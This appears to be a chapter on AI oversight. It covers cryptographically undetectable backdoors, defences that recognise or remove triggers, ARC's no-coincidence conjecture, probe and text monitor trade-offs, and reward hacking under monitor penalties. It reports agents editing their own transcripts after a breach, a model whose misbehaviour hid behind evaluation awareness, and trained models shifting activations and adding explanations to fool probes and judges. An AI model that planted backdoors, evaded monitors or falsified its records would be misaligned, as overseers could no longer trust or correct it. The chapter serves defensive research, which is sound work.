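People call a flaw undetectable in three quite different situations.

A flaw can escape every level if the monitor's record looks the same with the flaw as without it. Detecting the flaw then requires a different record.

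In another case, the flaw leaves a trace that a monitor with unlimited time would find, but the search would take more computation than anyone could finish, like decrypting a message without the key.

In the third case, a practical check would have found the trace, but nobody ran it. Examples include the source tags in the horse photographs and the background blur that heatmaps and concept tests missed.

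Most of the failures in earlier sections were of this last kind. Showing that a trace is absent or infeasible to find requires a proof, because a better monitor might succeed where an earlier search failed.

### A trigger on one input in a million

Behavioural tests give a simple example of an absent trace. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million and otherwise acts exactly like a sound model. If an auditor draws *N* test inputs at random, the chance that at least one of them sets off the flaw is

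1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

If a flaw appears in one test in a million on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5% in 100,000 tests, 63% in a million and 95% in 3 million. An auditor who runs 100,000 tests therefore has a more than 90% chance of getting the same record that a sound model would produce. No monitor of that record can have an advantage above 0.095, however much computing power it has.

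Running three million tests may be feasible for a small classifier but not for an agent that works for hours on each task, and someone still has to recognise the one bad output among the results. But a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day would encounter the trigger about ten times a day.

The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. If the trigger is some sign that nobody is testing the model, it never occurs in a test, so running more tests doesn't help. The weights still contain the backdoor, so an auditor with white-box access might hope to find it there.

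### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells customers instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of the loan amount so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's tests on ordinary applications do not reveal the backdoor.

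A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even with the model's complete description, including its weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

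Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to the weights and training data.

The trace of such a backdoor is in the weights but infeasible to find. From this it may seem a short step to the claim that oversight can fail at every level. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

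1. Some backdoored models have weights that no efficient algorithm can tell from those of sound models.
2. An overseer who inspects a model in advance can compute every other record of it efficiently from the weights, so the other records cannot help.
3. The models that people actually use could have flaws of this kind.
4. An overseer who cannot find a flaw in advance cannot notice it when it acts.
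5. An overseer who cannot detect a flaw cannot prevent the harm it does.

The theorem supplies premise 1. Premise 2 applies the data-processing argument, which holds here even for monitors with limited computing power, because running one efficient procedure after another is still efficient. If a probe or a circuit tracer could reliably expose such a backdoor on test inputs, a monitor could detect the backdoor efficiently by computing the tool's record from the weights and reading it, which the theorem rules out.

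Premise 3 is much less certain. The white-box theorem covers two simple kinds of model, neither of which is a large language model. For models in general, the 2022 paper proves only black-box undetectability. The theorem also assumes that someone who knows some cryptography hid the flaw on purpose, so it doesn't cover flaws that arise by accident in training. Even deliberately planted flaws can leave clear traces, as they did in the sleeper agents.

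A buyer can also make it harder to plant a flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss schemes in which the buyer fixes the training procedure, supplies the random numbers it uses, and demands a proof that the company followed it. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach is also much harder to apply when the buyer depends on the company's expertise and not just its computers.

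Premise 4 rests on a confusion between judging a model and judging a single run. The theorem applies to an inspector who has the model but not the trigger. A monitor that watches the model run sees the input that triggers the flaw and what the model does next. For example, a loan officer might notice that the model had approved an applicant with no income. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that a tampered model's written reasoning, attention patterns and circuit readings could all look normal, but comparing the user's request with the output still exposed the tampering.

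Premise 5 is false as stated, because a bank can get rid of any backdoor without finding it by discarding the suspect model and training its own. The interesting question is whether it can do so more cheaply.

The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a stranger's model by inspecting it, but it doesn't prove that oversight fails at every level. A separate body of theory covers how much an overseer can achieve by watching for the trigger or by removing the backdoor without first detecting it.

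### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, played with functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a sound function *f* from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, *x*\*.
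3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and an ordinary random input, or *f*\* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can run it on as many fresh inputs as time allows. A defender who guesses wins half the time. If the defender wins with probability *w*, the advantage, as defined earlier, is 2*w* − 1, so a defender who wins 99% of games has an advantage of 0.98.

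The game depends on the trigger being random. For example, suppose the functions are those that answer yes on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing *f*, they could make *f* answer yes only on the trigger and *f*\* answer yes only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function with a single yes in a random place and an input on which it almost certainly answers no, so they could only guess.

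When the trigger is random, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds *c*" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single applicant, one such rule approves them and another refuses them, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

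If *d* is the VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ(*d*ε) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to *d*ε, up to constant factors. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is far below 1/*d*.

The attacker wins when ε reaches about 1/*d* because there are *d* inputs on which the class can produce every pattern. If these inputs are equally likely, the attacker can pick a random pattern for *f* and flip its answer on one of them, the trigger. The answers on the other *d* − 1 inputs give no information about what the flipped answer should have been, so the flaw leaves no trace that a monitor could find with any amount of computing power.

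When ε is smaller, *f*\* rarely deviates from an ordinary function in the class, and the defender can use this. The defender runs the suspect function on a batch of about *m* random inputs and uses the answers to predict what an ordinary function from the class would answer on the input being checked. After repeating this with many fresh batches, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual answer. The batches have to be large enough for good predictions, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which *f*\* deviates.

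The proof sets *m* to about 1/(5ε), so that at most a fifth of the batches contain a deviating input. With enough batches, the defender's chance of error is at most about 3*d*/*m*. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and a trigger on one input in a million, *m* is 200,000 and the chance of error is at most 30/200,000, or 0.015%.

A rare trigger is harder to find by random testing but easier to recognise at run time, because a function that is correct on almost every input provides more information about what its output on the trigger should have been. This is of doubtful practical value for large models, though, because the VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than roughly one input in billions.

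That bound is for the worst function in the class, and a trained model may be easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues describe a second defence, which averages the answers of many functions close to the suspect one. The defender can check how accurate the averaging is for the suspect function, and can sometimes get a better guarantee than the worst-case bound.

### What an efficient defender can do

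The optimal voting defence takes exponential time, so no real overseer could run it on a large model. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defence also exists, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. The reverse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues constructed a contrived class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn.

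They also proved that if secure obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but reveals nothing else about how it works. An attacker who can do this can prevent any efficient defender from doing much better than chance, even when the defender can see the trigger.

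This only partly weakens the reply to premise 4. In the game, the answer is just yes or no, and the defender has no independent way to know which is right. An overseer of a real agent can often judge an action on its merits. For example, an overseer could see that publishing a malicious package was harmful without knowing whether it was normal for Mythos 5. The negative result applies to cases where the bad output looks as plausible as a good one, such as a single loan approval, a subtle error in a proof or a deliberately wrong answer on a test.

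Decision trees are a more encouraging case, because the defender can recognise the trigger from how the function computes its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that contains the answer. The defender runs the tree once and raises an alarm if the leaf is unusually deep.

To see why this works, suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has 1,000 leaves. Each question halves the remaining inputs, so a leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰, or about a billion. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, a random input would reach one of them less than one time in a million. Suppose the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁶⁰. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. For so few answers to change, the depths of those two leaves must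 add up to more than 60, so at least one is deeper than 30. The trigger is random, so it almost never reaches such a deep leaf in the original tree. The deep leaf must therefore nearly always be in the backdoored tree, where the defender will see it.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this type mechanistic, since it uses the structure of the computation and doesn't try to relearn the function. It works at the level of circuits, and simple versions can fail there. One might try to protect a logical formula, for example, by checking whether any of its gates receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample in which the original formula is

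*xₙ* AND *xₙ*₋₁,

and the backdoored one is logically equivalent to

(*x*₁ AND *x*₂ AND … AND *xₙ*₋₁) OR (*xₙ* AND *xₙ*₋₁).

They disagree on only one input, where every variable is true except the last. Written as above, the backdoor is easy to spot, because the first bracket is true for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. But Read rewrote the backdoored formula as a long nested expression in which every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checks the gates one by one detects nothing unusual on the trigger. Whether the flaw is detectable depends on how the formula is written, even though the function is the same. A mechanistic defence might have to rewrite the formula before analysing it.

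Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when signs of training are present and stops when they are missing. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is random, while a deceptive model's "trigger" arises from its architecture and training data. A defence that relearns the function might also relearn the deception, because a similar learning process produced it. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of the computation for inferring that the model is no longer in training, but they concede that few examples exist.

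Access to the whole training process gives an overseer of a deceptive model one advantage over the defender in the game. In the proof about obfuscated circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily recognise the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence can neutralise any backdoor in a model without establishing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without checking for germs first. Washing removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

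The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers up to 99, wrapping round to 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of problems. Someone wants to know 36 + 59 but cannot trust the program on that sum. They pick a random number, say 20, and use the program to compute 36 + 20 and 59 − 20. It returns 56 and 39, which they then add with the program to get 95. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

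No one ever looks for the program's errors. If somebody had rigged the program to get 36 + 59 wrong, it would hardly matter, because the procedure almost never runs the program on that sum directly.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the correct predictions lie close to a straight line. Suppose a model estimates rents from floor area, and an attacker may have corrupted its estimate for a flat of 100 square metres. The defender instead gets the model's estimates for two other flats. If these are 140 for 40 square metres and 180 for 60, the line through them gives 260 for 100 square metres, and this result doesn't depend on the model's own estimate for that flat.

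With many input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspect input. The sampling method makes each point, on its own, as random as an ordinary input, so the flaw probably doesn't affect the model's output at either one. The defender repeats this and takes the median. This requires no correctly labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables, whereas training a new linear model would require more data as the variables increased.

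The method reduces accuracy. In the example, an error of 1 in each of the two estimates can move the result by up to 5, because the line extends well beyond the two points. With *n* variables, the basic method enlarges errors by a factor proportional to *n*. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this factor when the noise in the correct labels is harmless. They also extend the method to curved rules described by polynomials, where errors can grow far more.

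This approach cleans one answer at a time. For another family of tasks, the 2024 paper shows how to produce an entire clean model. Any yes-or-no function of many switches is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain switches is on. In these tasks, every pattern that matters has a substantial weight. A suspect model can't be accurate without containing all of these patterns, so the defender can use it to list them. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from trusted examples. The attacker has no influence on the result, since any sufficiently accurate model would have led to the same list. The suspect model is still useful, because finding which patterns matter can be the hardest part of learning from scratch.

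An earlier defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers, is less secure. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. For example, the attacker could corrupt the model's answers for one input and all those near it while hardly affecting the model's overall accuracy.

The defences of 2024 assume nothing about what the attacker did to the model, except that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They do make assumptions about the task. The proofs cover inputs spread evenly over a known range and correct answers that follow one of a few simple kinds of rule. Nobody knows whether anything similar holds for writing software or answering medical questions. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this type can work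 for every task with fewer resources than retraining, because if the correct answers have no structure, knowing one doesn't help the defender find any other.

The two theories of defence restrict the attacker in opposite ways.

| | Recognising the trigger | Removing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can use | The full description of the model | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with trusted examples |
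| What the defender must produce | A verdict on one input | An answer or model that the backdoor cannot influence |

Neither theory covers an attacker who controls both the task and the trigger. The removal theory fits the bank case better, because the dishonest company can choose which customers to favour but can't change who repays their loans.

### Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

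These defences rely on special structure in the task or in the class of functions. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors, is seeking a more general defence. It believes that whenever a computation does something very unlikely to happen by chance, the computation's structure contains a reason for it, and that an algorithm could use such reasons to detect flaws.

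The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

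The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3*n* bits into another string of 3*n* bits in such a way that the input can be recovered from the output. Some of these circuits have a peculiar property: no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. For a circuit that behaves randomly, this would be an astonishing coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is about

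(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, that is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the algorithm accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation, but it is weaker than a proof because the algorithm may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property.

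Without that allowance, the algorithm would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked feature, there is a short proof of that fact. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false. The centre believes the weaker statement because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle, and has said that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction. In March 2025, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* showed that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. The conjecture is therefore a stronger claim than it first appears, but the result doesn't settle whether it is true.

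An overseer with an explanation of why a trained model does well on its training data could check whether the model's answer to a new input came about for the same reason. If the answer came about for another reason, such as a backdoor or an attempt to fool the grader, the overseer would have grounds to raise an alarm even if the answer looked fine. The centre calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The explanation might be as large as the model and unreadable to people, so a program would have to use it.

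So far this remains a hope. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that nobody has managed to state mechanistic anomaly detection as a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. The centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a model and using it.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding one may be infeasible. Winer accepts that if someone had deliberately obfuscated a model's weights, analysing the model after training would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a second algorithm that runs alongside the training and builds the explanation, using about as much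 computing power as the training itself.

Monitoring training would not expose every backdoor. The 2022 theorem still holds when whoever planted the backdoor reveals the training data and the random numbers used, so a complete record of a dishonest company's training run could show no sign of the backdoor. Monitoring makes more sense for a developer that trains its own models and worries about unintended flaws.

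Progress has been more concrete on a related problem, estimating a model's failure rate without first observing a failure. *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The catastrophe then happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and an auditor would need about that many random tests to measure its frequency. An auditor who knew that the conditions were independent could measure the frequency of each one separately, with about 3 million tests in total, and multiply the three frequencies.

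Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something similar for real, if very simple, networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method uses the weights and the known distribution of the inputs to calculate, layer by layer, how the activations will be distributed, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the squared error. Its advantage grew as the events to be estimated became rarer, and rare events are the ones random tests miss. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. A trained network contains structure that the method does not take into account, and a backdoor would be part of that structure.

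Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever neural networks do. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable, and about a 10% chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the centre will find out within 6 to 12 months.

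## How to choose which levels to watch

No theory yet gives overseers of large language models a general defence. Companies must still choose which records to monitor with limited computing power and few people, and researchers give them conflicting advice.

### What researchers recommend

Supporters of reading the chain of thought expect it to remain useful because models can't do hard tasks without it and often write out their steps on easier tasks too, though a change in training could remove that habit. The text is useful if it exposes even some flaws that other monitors would miss.

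*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says its present monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it suggests that the evidence was in the text and nobody was reading it.

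Henry also sees the case as a warning about relying on text. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale edits. It could not rule out having missed better ones. METR could not run the main model involved, and its 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations, the only record the agents had not been trying to edit.

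Anthropic's interpretability team wants more monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that a model's text will reveal less as more of its thinking "takes place internally without being verbalized". Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey says the new monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

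In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team advise researchers to pick a task with a checkable result and use whatever method works on it, trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when those fail. They learned this after spending much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, which they later found was a poor guide to whether the tools were useful.

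Nanda and colleagues also cite an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a change reflects evaluation awareness rather than a side effect of the steering.

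In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He disputes that this goal is dead, pointing to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that this knowledge should still apply when the model changes, whereas a method that happens to score well on today's models may not.

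Sceptics of this goal argue that large models may have no mechanism simple enough for a person to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares them to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were accurate, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A summary may also leave out unusual cases, which are where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

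The essay also criticises the field's record. One team spent months tracing how the model Chinchilla did a single task, but when the task's format changed slightly, the components they had found explained less. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has already led to many improvements, such as better image classifiers and more efficient language models. But these gains in capability don't show that anyone can use circuits to find flaws.

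The compression argument is more convincing about explanation than about detection, because a monitor doesn't have to summarise the model. The essay also recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model, so someone sceptical of circuits can still agree with Lindsey about monitoring activations.

### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes down to three predictions.

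The choice depends partly on whether written reasoning will stay informative. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down, a trend that supports Lindsey's position. But written reasoning may stay informative longer for some flaws than for others, because some require far more reasoning. An overseer who mainly fears long, complicated attacks can rely on it for longer than one who fears bias or deliberate wrong answers.

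It is also unclear whether internal readings remain accurate on kinds of flaw that were not in their training data. The best evidence from a working product is mixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mostly short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. A standard linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

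The averaging was largely to blame. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack each score 5 and the other 899,980 tokens each score −1. The average is

(20 × 5 − 899,980 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.9999,

which is almost exactly the score of a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over a sliding window of ten tokens and took the highest result. In this example, that gives 5. The table compares the two probes with language models that read the prompt as text.

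| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as a story | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. The better probe came close to the language models on this measure but did much worse than Flash on the disguised attacks, so handling one kind of shift did not prepare it for another. Taking the highest score also risks false alarms, since a longer prompt gives a probe more chances to be wrong, and one variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

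These probes detect malicious users rather than flaws in the model, and the prompt contains all the evidence required. A model's concealed motive may be harder to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

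Gao's position implies that a detector built on something people understand should generalise better than one that learned a correlation. Nanda and colleagues similarly expected a probe built on a few interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. This result is evidence against the general idea, though it doesn't directly test Gao's claim, because a list of features is much less than a full mechanism.

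The choice of level also depends on whether anyone can name the flaw in advance. If someone can, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it and training a simple detector. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding things nobody expected. A person or language model reading the transcript can also find the unexpected, and black-box tools did best on *AuditBench*, where the agent was not told which behaviour to look for. A company trying to stop a known kind of cheating could therefore reasonably choose a different level from one trying to learn what else is wrong with its model.

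### What monitoring costs

Probes are the cheapest internal monitors to run because they add only a small calculation to activations the model already computes. A language model used as a monitor has to process the whole transcript itself, which can double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language models used for the same purpose.

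Training a probe can be more expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A different probe design achieved similar accuracy without that expense.

Careful reading of text can be costly even after an incident, when the overseer knows where to look. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach cost roughly $400,000 in AI model fees. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, though some of the money went on other material, such as 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

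Natural language autoencoders require far more compute than probes. Sampling a million transcripts as densely as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 would take 150 billion tokens of descriptions. Attribution graphs are infeasible at that scale because they require so much manual work.

Because of these costs, it makes sense to run the cheapest monitor on everything and the expensive ones on whatever it flags. OpenAI monitors its internal traffic this way. Its system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

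Kramár and colleagues tested a simpler version, called a cascade. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap, but the saving is too large to be due to chance.

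### Two monitors and a million transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are flawed. A probe catches 90% of the flawed ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. A language model that reads the text catches 80% and raises false alarms on 0.5%. The company can choose to flag a transcript only when both monitors flag it, or whenever at least one does.

If the monitors err independently, both will flag 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the flawed transcripts, and at least one will flag 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%. Both will falsely flag 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005% of the sound ones, or about 50. The table also shows what happens if the errors overlap completely and the text reader fires only where the probe also fires.

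| Rule for raising the alarm | Flawed transcripts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Text reader alone | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Either fires, independent errors | 98 | 14,949 | 0.7% |
| Both fire, complete overlap | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Either fires, complete overlap | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

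If the probe flags everything the text reader flags, combining the two monitors adds nothing. Requiring both to flag an output gives the same result as the text reader alone, and requiring only one gives the same result as the probe alone.

Real monitors will usually fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of flawed transcripts that both miss is

0.1 × 0.2 + ρ√(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

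When the correlation between the two monitors' misses is ρ = 0.3, 5.6% of the flawed transcripts get past both, so accepting a flag from either monitor catches about 94% of them, rather than the 98% it would catch if the misses were uncorrelated. The correlation can't exceed two-thirds here, because the probe misses only 10% of the flawed transcripts and the share missed by both monitors can't be larger than that.

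False alarms are much more sensitive to correlation. The same formula gives

0.01 × 0.005 + ρ√(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 0.00005 + 0.007ρ.

A correlation of only 0.1 between the two monitors' false alarms raises the number of joint false alarms from 50 to about 750. Such a correlation is plausible, since a harmless transcript about computer security, for example, may set off both monitors.

The better rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends ten minutes on each one, requiring both monitors to flag a transcript takes about 20 hours of work when their errors are independent, while accepting a flag from either takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's time. If an alarm only sends the transcript to another program, 15,000 false alarms may be tolerable, and it is worth catching the 26 extra flawed transcripts.

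Running the probe first and sending only the transcripts it flags to the text reader gives the same result as requiring both to flag a transcript, but the reader checks just 10,089 transcripts instead of a million. The ten flawed transcripts that the probe misses never reach the reader. Adding a random 1% of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help, since that sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

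To learn how much its monitors overlap, a company therefore needs transcripts it knows are flawed, not ordinary traffic. Out of 100 such transcripts, it would expect two to get past both monitors if their errors are independent and ten if their errors overlap completely. But the flaws in these transcripts have to resemble the ones that will occur in use, and the company may not know what those are.

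### Training a model against its monitor

A company that can detect a flaw will want to train it away, and the obvious method is to penalise the model whenever the monitor fires. Baker and colleagues showed that penalising written plans to cheat can teach a model to hide them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties based on monitors of activations and monitors of answers.

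Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests, so that any code passed. Each experiment had ten runs with the training data in different orders. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the text monitor read only its answers.

The probe had learned to detect reward hacking from other kinds of task. The text judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention this loophole. The monitored model lost points when a monitor flagged its answer. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking, meaning that answers using the loophole outnumbered correct ones or that the model's answers had degenerated.

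The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first found ways of cheating that the probe had never been good at recognising. Later, its activations changed so that the same text looked more innocent to the probe. Wong and colleagues measured this by running one text through both the trained model and the original model and calculating

representation drift = (probe score in the trained model) − (probe score in the original model).

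A negative result means that the evidence is still in the text but has become harder for the probe to find in the activations. The same change in the activations could mislead other internal tools without visibly changing what the model writes.

The model learned to add explanations when the text judge monitored it. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of the hacks without a monitor and 29% with one, and printed lists of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was wrong more often about hacks with these features, but the correlations were tiny (between −0.02 and −0.12), so the explanations probably account for only part of the evasion.

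#### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with simulated ones that gave the true verdict but randomly flipped it some of the time. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, because they have no pattern.

Their figures for the 90% monitor show why cheating stops paying. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points but loses 3 with a probability of 0.9. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and loses 3 points with a probability of 0.1. The expected rewards are

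cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

If the model finds a way to cheat that the monitor never flags, cheating earns the full 3.5 points, and the monitor's average accuracy before training no longer matters.

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the judge, and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

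Wong and colleagues got better results with a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs of this exact task. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the model didn't hack and its activations didn't shift. On seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted about as much as with the original probe. Doing every training run once beforehand to get such a probe would probably cost too much for a large model.

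#### How hard to press

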